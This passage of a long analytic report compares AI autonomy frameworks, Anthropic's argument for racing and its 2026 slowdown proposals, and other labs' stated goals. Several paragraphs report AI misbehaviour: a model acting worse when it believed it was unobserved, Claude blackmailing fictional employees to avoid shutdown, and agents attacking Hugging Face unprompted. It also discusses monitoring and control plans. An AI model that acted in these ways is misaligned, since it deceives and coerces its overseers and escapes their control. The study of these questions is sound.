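Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Morris and colleagues hold that people do not have to give a system all the autonomy its ability allows. Their example is a car that can drive itself anywhere. People could still choose to drive it for pleasure, to teach a learner, to take a driving test, or because bad weather had made its sensors unreliable. Similarly, a law firm could use a Virtuoso AGI only to check citations.

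This is a good reply to the claim that high ability automatically brings autonomy, but it has two limits. First, people may not keep an able system at a low level of autonomy even though they can, because a firm whose competitors let their AI work unsupervised will be tempted to do the same. Second, the reply assumes that the system stays at whatever level people choose. Morris and colleagues warn that an AI at one of the two highest levels of ability might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal. A system that did this would have more autonomy than anyone intended.

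Morris and colleagues may also need to revise their forecast about personal assistants. They listed autonomous assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected them to require at least Virtuoso AGI. Companies have since launched assistants that run all day, including Google's Gemini Spark. But an assistant can run all day without being fully autonomous, which for Morris and colleagues includes acting as people intend without constant oversight and knowing when to consult them.

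### The cognitive framework of 2026

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test for their levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, sets out a plan for one. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or computer commands), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

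Testing would proceed in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results form its cognitive profile.

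This is stricter than the 2023 grid in that Burnell and colleagues would regard a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness, whereas a system can reach a level on the grid while failing at some tasks. But it is easier in that they compare the system with a broad sample of adults, not with people skilled at each task. They name no score at which a system becomes AGI, and think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. They also say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw up a full profile.

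Two of the listed abilities sound like acting without prompts. Executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, and memory includes prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at a certain time or event, such as buying milk when you get to the shop. But a system can set goals without choosing its overall aim. For example, it could break "organise a conference" into twenty smaller goals without having decided to hold the conference. Prospective memory may depend partly on the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, so a model with a built-in scheduler might score better than the same model without one.

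They distinguish these abilities from a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They consider propensities important but leave them for other research. Whether an AGI would start tasks unasked depends largely on its propensities, so a complete cognitive profile would not be enough to predict this.

### Autonomy as a designer's decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington separate autonomy from ability more sharply than DeepMind does. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that a capable agent can be useful at any level of autonomy and that a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks, whereas DeepMind's scale pairs more autonomy with more ability.

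They grade autonomy by the user's role. To show that this role can change while the agent's ability stays the same, they imagine one agent that keeps the same model and tools throughout. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

- **L1, operator:** The user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked.
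- **L2, collaborator:** They agree on a plan and divide it up, and the user can take over any part at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's views on matters such as which research to explore further.
- **L4, approver:** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, for example because it needs a password, or when it wants permission for an important step.
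- **L5, observer:** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of what it is doing and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The two scales use some of the same words differently. "Consultant" refers to the AI on DeepMind's scale and to the user on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request, so even at L5 the work begins with a request. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, their levels don't distinguish an agent that starts work unprompted from one that never does. Their levels also don't cover where an agent's goals come from. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat the capacity to form objectives as part of a separate dimension, goal-directed behaviour, and reserve "autonomy" for working without outside guidance.

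Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure autonomy that also depends on ability. Testers would first let the agent work alone on a set of tasks, then add more and more help from a user until it reached a chosen success rate. The less help it needed, the higher its level. But an agent designed to work alone might get a lower level because it failed at difficult tasks, even though its design hadn't changed. The test would measure how much autonomy an agent can handle at least as much as how much its developer gave it.

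Organisations that use agents have nonetheless found the distinction useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to rate the risks of agents that an organisation builds for itself, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large company, assesses an agent's ability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. Ability informs how much autonomy the agent gets but does not determine it, so a company can approve a very able agent for work that a person must check.

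### Gemini Deep Research on both scales

Gemini Deep Research, a Google product, plans how to investigate a user's question, searches the web and writes a report. Feng and colleagues put the version available in June 2025 at L3. At that level, the agent plans and carries out most of the work, while the user contributes preferences and can ask for changes.

The product is harder to place on DeepMind's scale. It starts work when a user asks it to, which fits Level 2, where the AI has a substantial role but only when a person invokes it. It then leads while the user gives feedback, which sounds more like Level 4. Level 2 is probably the better choice, because it is the only level whose description includes who starts the work, and that description is accurate here. But Level 2 would then cover both a system that can make hundreds of decisions in a row and one that summarises a document, which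 is one of Morris and colleagues' examples of that level.

The difficulty arises because DeepMind's scale combines the question of who starts the work with the question of who directs it afterwards. Used this way, Deep Research takes many steps without being prompted, but it never starts a task on its own. If Google added a timer that told it to investigate the same question every Monday, it would fit the description of Level 2 less well, even though it would do the same work on each report. But Feng and colleagues would have no reason to move it from L3.

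### DeepMind's reasons for pursuing AGI

Burnell and colleagues say that AGI could speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help to solve some of humanity's most pressing problems. They mention universal assistants, personalised learning and new tools for scientists. Apart from these benefits, they think a machine with all of people's cognitive capabilities would be a "philosophical milestone". Morris and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as a goal that many researchers have pursued since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually regarded as the start of AI research.

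In DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that AGI will bring significant benefits along with a risk of incidents severe enough to harm humanity as a whole. They plan for systems at Level 4 of the performance scale and think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Their plan covers conversational systems as well as agents, so here too DeepMind treats autonomy as something an AGI may or may not have.

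Faster research seems to be the benefit that needs the most autonomy. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and development and so set off a runaway cycle of improvement, or intelligence explosion. This cycle could not run at full speed if a person had to approve every step. They recognise that it might leave people very little time to notice problems, and suggest that AI may have to take over some of the safety work. They assume that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that ability won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. They rely on this to test their methods on each generation of systems before the next. But if the cycle began, those generations could follow one another very quickly.

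Shah and colleagues allow for the possibility that an AI system will exceed the limits its designers set. Their first line of defence against a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions is to train it well. In case that fails, their second is to restrict what the system can access and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. They leave goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, to future work.

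## Why Anthropic builds a technology it calls dangerous

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet it competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable systems. Like them, it expects enormous benefits from AI. Its case for building the technology itself depends heavily on the claim that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the builders.

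### The argument and its evidence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early public account of its strategy. Put in order, and with some help from later essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the reasoning is:

1. Powerful AI is coming, perhaps soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Researchers can't learn to make such AI safe without studying the most capable models of the day, which the industry calls frontier models.
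3. A careful developer at the frontier can influence how everyone else builds and regulates AI.
4. A careful company therefore makes the world safer by joining the race than by staying out.

To support the first premise, Anthropic pointed in 2023 to scaling laws, which several of its founders had worked out in 2019. These laws describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room for more growth. Anthropic expected roughly another thousandfold increase over five years. By comparison, GPT-3 had taken only about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2 and was a large improvement on it. The company thought this evidence supported a more than 10 percent chance that broadly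 human-level AI would arrive within a decade.

These trends suggest that a company with enough money could build powerful AI, but they don't show that other companies would build it just as soon without Anthropic. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that the recipe is so simple that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Later that year he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This supports his case, because if one of them closed tomorrow, the others would probably not be far behind. But companies that chase one another will stay close together however fast the group is moving, so the small gaps don't show how fast the group would move with one fewer competitor.

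Anthropic gives several reasons for the second premise. The most serious problems may not appear until models approach human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Later findings give this some support. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model internally so that it would believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Researchers could not have found this problem in a model too weak to tell a test from ordinary use.

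But careful people could have access to frontier models without building them. Anthropic replied in 2023 that some of the research, such as studying a model's internal workings, requires more access than an outside customer gets. By 2026 Amodei was urging every frontier company to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. If that works, outsiders could do at least part of the safety research without starting a rival company.

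The 2023 statement says little about the third premise. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the statement, Matuschak complains that it doesn't explain why other laboratories would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers an explanation he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. He asks people who accept a job because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

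This could well happen, but the account is Amodei's own and he gives no figures. Better evidence comes from September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but thinks the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised.

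### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, says he dislikes the term AGI. He writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defines as a model with the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, such as text, video, a mouse and the internet.
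- It does more than answer questions. People can give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it does them "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

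He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The third property covers steps a system takes without prompting while it does assigned work. Suppose a hospital asks such a system to find out why a drug fails in some patients. Over three weeks, the system might read thousands of papers, order materials, run experiments and abandon two theories without further instructions. But the hospital chose the project, and a system that did nothing until someone assigned it a task could still meet every part of the definition.

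Anthropic had been less definite in 2023, when it wrote that it remained to be determined whether future systems would act independently or merely produce information for people. Amodei's definition requires considerable independence because his hopes for science depend on it. He thinks powerful AI could compress a century of progress into five to ten years, reducing poverty and improving physical and mental health, government and people's sense of meaning.

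Amodei discusses biology in most detail, and argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, account for much of its progress. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. AI could fill that role only if it designed and directed experiments as well as analysing the results. Even then it would have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to finish.

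In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the same definition to describe what could go wrong. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027, and lists five dangers:

- The systems might have hostile aims and act on them.
- They might obey terrorists or other people bent on destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
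- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if they took part peacefully in the economy.
- The sheer speed of change might destabilise society in ways that are hard to foresee.

Only the first danger requires a system to have harmful aims that nobody gave it. An AI that did exactly what it was told could still help a terrorist or put millions of people out of work.

On the first danger, Amodei thinks AI could develop unprompted goals by accident in training, but he doesn't think high ability makes them inevitable. Some people think AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because developers train it to do what people ask. He replies that training is unpredictable and has already produced deception and cheating. Others think very capable systems will inevitably seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. He considers this too simple, since it assumes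 that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, while real models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. A model might, for example, come to imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction.

Amodei's evidence includes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that it was going to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. Even if he is right, the blackmail doesn't show that Claude had an aim of its own, because staying on can also be a means to a goal it was given.

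### Whether joining the race lowers the risk

Even if all three premises are true, Anthropic could still make the world more dangerous by making powerful AI arrive sooner. Amodei admits that there is "a real tension", because a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but being ahead "also accelerates the field".

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the first powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company stays out of the race. If the company joins, its research and example make the leading developer safer, whoever that is, and the risk falls by 5 percentage points. But the extra competition also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and each month of lost preparation raises the risk by half a percentage point.

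| | Company stays out | Joins, AI arrives 6 months sooner | Joins, AI arrives 16 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of safer practices | 0 | −5 points | −5 points |
| Effect of lost time | 0 | +3 points | +8 points |
| **Total risk** | **20%** | **18%** | **23%** |

Joining lowers the risk if $b > c \times m$, where safer practices remove $b$ points of risk, AI arrives $m$ months sooner, and each lost month adds $c$ points. With these numbers, joining lowers the risk only if AI arrives less than ten months sooner. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities, so two people who accept all of Anthropic's premises could still disagree about whether the company should exist.

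Amodei implies that $m$ is small when he says others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic's benefit is too small to justify the race. He argues that the company leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks such an example has less force.

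Anthropic has a mixed record on holding back AI capabilities. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that, according to the post, it described as advancing the frontier.

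A lost month may also matter more at some times than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, Anthropic may have done little harm by speeding up AI development in its early years, as long as it didn't also shorten the period when research is most useful.

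This defence has two problems. First, if researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, then working at the frontier also did less for safety research at the time than the second premise suggests. Second, governments need time to prepare, however much researchers can learn from the models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If AI arrives a year early, a slow legislature has one year less to prepare, regardless of when the acceleration happened.

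### When a prediction helps to make itself true

The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway can be self-fulfilling. Suppose three companies would all prefer to wait, but each expects the other two to go ahead. All three then build it, and each can cite the others as proof that it was right, even though none would have built it without expecting the others to.

Something similar may have happened among the leading companies in 2026. Devor cites a Bloomberg report in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman had told OpenAI's employees the company was open to slowing down, but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. The next day Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. So the heads of two of the main rivals were willing to slow down, at least under some conditions, while their companies continued to race.

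Amodei recognises that beliefs can work this way, since he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He could reply that Anthropic would not have ended this cycle by staying out, because plenty of builders don't share its worries. He also sees no way to enforce an agreement on authoritarian governments. This is a reasonable defence of one company's decision to join, but a weaker one of treating the whole industry's pace as fixed, because companies and governments might be able to change that together.

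### From a pause pledge to calls for a slowdown

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. This plan led to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires more safeguards as models become more capable.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the first premise, because a company that stops alone may gain the world very little time and lose its own influence. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, as they usually are. The change also makes the Race to the Top less convincing, since rivals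 can copy a company in dropping a promise as well as in making one.

In January, a month before the change, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought only "a slight moderation" was possible, with democracies denying advanced chips to authoritarian states and using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

His position then changed quickly. In June he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that Anthropic had also suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, if the leading laboratories took part and could prove they had complied. In July, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which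 asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

In September, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

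He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress with government help, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. None of these steps involved halting training. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, while Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. However, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

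On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

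The company also began testing a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this would last about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, and that regulators could extend it. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each new model before using it to help build the next one.

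OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. By early December, both companies were publicly proposing limits on a technology they were still developing. Amodei had accepted that companies and governments could change the pace of AI, but he still thought they could not and should not stop it.

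### Commercial interest and the promise to stop

Anthropic has a large financial stake in this argument. It sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before the second pacing essay, and UA.News puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

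Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the six-week delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which listed it as a risk to investors. The company kept releasing products in the meantime.

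The prospectus also gives Anthropic some support, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

A financial motive does not make the argument wrong. Outsiders can check some of it, such as whether models improve with more computing power or whether rivals adopt Anthropic's practices, but they can't easily check how much risk Anthropic removes or how much sooner it makes powerful AI arrive. The conclusion depends on those two estimates, which are also the ones self-interest could most easily affect. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its work might bias its view of how fast AI would progress.

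Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that he explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor why he expects to find out in time if it isn't. Anthropic described much the same problem in 2023, when it wrote that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems already existed. It concluded that it should always act as though it might be in one of the worst cases unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. By that standard, Anthropic would need positive evidence of safety to continue, not just a lack of warning signs.

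## What Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek say they are building

Like Amodei, some other developers avoid the term AGI. Meta says it is building "personal superintelligence", and Microsoft is working on "humanist superintelligence". Elon Musk announced xAI as a company that would build AGI, but it now describes its work in other terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, still names AGI as its goal. Of the four, only Microsoft describes a high degree of autonomy as something to limit.

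### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the company's aim in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence, which he did not define, was now "in sight". His main concern is who should direct such a system. He wants everyone to have their own, to help them reach goals they choose, such as creating something or being a better friend.

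Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to speed up progress in general, but he thinks this personal help may matter more than the wealth AI produces. He contrasts his plan with that of others in the industry, whom he doesn't name. He says they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". The goal of automating valuable work resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, although OpenAI also promises to spread the benefits widely.

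In Meta's plan the goals come from users, but the system might still act without a request. Zuckerberg expects people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears, and interact with the wearer throughout the day. The glasses could use this information only to give better answers. But if a user has said she wants to see more of her old friends, they might also suggest a visit, unprompted, when she walks past a friend's street. Meta's Muse assistant is the product to examine for such behaviour. The more a system infers about what its user wants, the harder it is to say that the user is directing it.

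Meta also says it will be careful about which models it open-sources, or releases for anyone to run and modify. This affects autonomy as well as safety, because once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it all day in a harness, whatever Meta intended.

### Microsoft's limits on autonomy

Microsoft's fullest statement is *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. He defines AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks. He wants superintelligence that works on particular problems, mostly within particular fields, and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He says it should remain subordinate to people, with "real restrictions on autonomy".

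Suleyman wants the limits because he expects a superintelligence to learn how to learn and so keep improving. A system that was safe one year might have changed by the next, so people would have to keep containing and aligning it for ever. Every company, government and start-up that built one would have to succeed at this. He says nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee it. He thinks a series of systems, each specialising in one field, would be easier to control.

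But a narrow system can still be highly autonomous, and specialisation does not necessarily prevent the danger that worries Suleyman most. A system that did only AI research would be narrow, yet it could improve itself or build a more capable successor. Preventing that would depend mainly on the restrictions on autonomy.

His three examples need different amounts of autonomy. The first is medicine. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, and says human doctors reach about 20 percent at most and order many more expensive tests. He also says that even specialists' pass rates are in the low single digits, so the human comparison is uncertain. Such a system fits his limits well because it can choose each test based on the last result while a doctor approves the choices. His second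 example, clean energy, includes AI that helps manage supply chains and power grids, where waiting for approval could do more harm.

The third, an AI companion for everyone, fits worst because it would have to deal with whatever came up in a person's life and so could hardly specialise in one field. Suleyman wants it to relieve people of the everyday mental load and get things done. Much of that load is noticing what needs doing, such as renewing a passport that is about to expire. A companion that waited for instructions would leave the noticing to its user. To do what he hopes, it would need to start without being prompted, though it could still ask before acting.

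Suleyman does not specify the restrictions, such as how long a system may work alone, which actions need permission, or whether it may set its own triggers. Microsoft could call an assistant restricted if it asks before sending each email, or if it works unsupervised for a week but can't spend money. This makes it hard to show whether a Microsoft product keeps his promise. He is also writing about his own team's systems, while Microsoft can use OpenAI's models as well.

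In the essay, he says humanist superintelligence will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". That fits poorly with his prediction, as reported in an undated Fortune headline, that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Headlines often overstate, and a forecast about the whole industry isn't a plan for one company's products. Still, AI that did all office work would need far more independence than a diagnostic system whose choices a doctor approves.

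Competition will also test these limits. Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the new team as a sign that Microsoft means to catch up in that race. The company's contract with OpenAI had previously restricted what he could do, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman admits in his essay that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. If customers prefer those systems, Microsoft will have to lose sales or drop some of its limits, unless other companies and governments agree to similar limits.

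### xAI's change of wording

When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, he said it would build "a good AGI with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported. He also said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

Musk's phrase could mean that understanding the universe is his reason for building AGI, or that it is the purpose of the AGI itself. If it is his reason, scientists might simply put their questions to the AGI. If it is the AGI's purpose, the system would have to choose its own questions, since nobody could list in advance everything there is to find out. It would still be following an extremely broad standing instruction from Musk, so its aim would not count as an unprompted goal.

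Quartz reports that xAI started as a public-benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, and that Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. It is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the company's mission as building "AI tools that assist researchers" and doesn't mention AGI. Assisting researchers suggests that people choose the questions, but the company doesn't directly say how independently its systems should work.

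Musk's original aim is now part of a larger one. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes SpaceX's mission, which is to settle other planets, understand "the true nature of the universe" and carry consciousness to the stars. In the same share offering, SpaceX estimated that its markets would be worth $28.5 trillion if it won every possible customer, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*.

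### DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI

DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality", and says it wants to unravel the mystery of AGI "with curiosity". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer. In an interview translated as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next, and he seems to have seen that difficulty as a reason to pursue it.

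Liang also gave a national reason in a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. His interviewer said that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama models and built applications on top. Liang replied that this made sense for applications, "but our destination is AGI", so DeepSeek had to study new designs that did more with limited computing power. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their model design and training and their use of data were each half as efficient. He said the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and that China could not remain a follower forever. He guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years.

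In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise money in the short term. By May 2026 DeepSeek had completed its first outside funding round, raising 50 billion yuan, 40 percent of it from Liang himself. Momentum Works has translated parts of a supposed transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors, but warns that Liang has not confirmed it.

If the transcript is genuine, Liang has the same goal as before but a more definite plan for reaching it. DeepSeek wants each model first to help its own researchers build the next one, and only then to be useful to others. Liang says this help "isn't working autonomously yet, only in tandem with people". The word "yet" suggests he expects this to change. He hopes AGI will eventually develop the next version of itself and, once it has a body, the next robot, but he does not say who would decide what the next version should be for.

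Liang thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He says today's agents are limited because they lack it. A model with this ability would still run only when something called it. But an assistant that had learned how its employer works would need fewer instructions, and its employer might trust it to find its own tasks.

Liang seems less concerned than Suleyman about the risks. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

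### Four kinds of reason

| Company | Stated goal | Main reasons | Acting independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Individual empowerment | Users choose the goals; devices interact with them all day |
| Microsoft (2025) | Humanist superintelligence, mostly for particular fields | Health, energy, daily help, economic growth | "Real restrictions on autonomy", not specified |
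| xAI, now SpaceXAI (2023–2026) | First "a good AGI", now tools for researchers | Understanding the universe | Nothing direct; tools assist people |
| DeepSeek (2023–2026) | AGI | Curiosity, Chinese originality, a more efficient society | Not autonomous "yet"; hopes AGI will build its successor |

Meta's main reason for building advanced AI is to empower individuals, and the same aim explains Microsoft's companion. It supports building a system that does work for people, but not one that makes their choices for them. For example, a machine that plays the piano doesn't help someone who wants to learn to play it herself.

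Scientific knowledge is xAI's main aim and also matters to DeepSeek and Microsoft. SpaceXAI says it builds AI to advance human comprehension, which is a stricter aim than making discoveries. If a system worked alone for a year and produced a correct theory that no physicist could follow, it would have advanced knowledge but not human comprehension. People who want to understand the universe therefore have a reason to stay involved in the work, even if that slows it down.

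Economic gain is the strongest reason to remove people from the process. Suleyman mentions that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hopes AI will raise world economic growth to 10 percent a year, a figure that METR lists among the economic definitions of AGI. At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with more than 23 years at 3 percent. Supervision could limit growth, so Microsoft's hopes for growth conflict with its restrictions on autonomy. Suppose AI can do an hour-long job if a worker spends 15 minutes explaining the task and checking the result. However fast the AI becomes, the worker can finish at most four such jobs an hour. If explaining and checking took one minute, the limit would be 60.

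Competition pushes a company that is behind to hurry and catch up with whatever its rivals are selling, which doesn't explain why it would choose AGI over something else. Liang has a broader reason, which is that he wants China to contribute original technology, but he could say the same about computer chips.

### The objection to AGI as a goal

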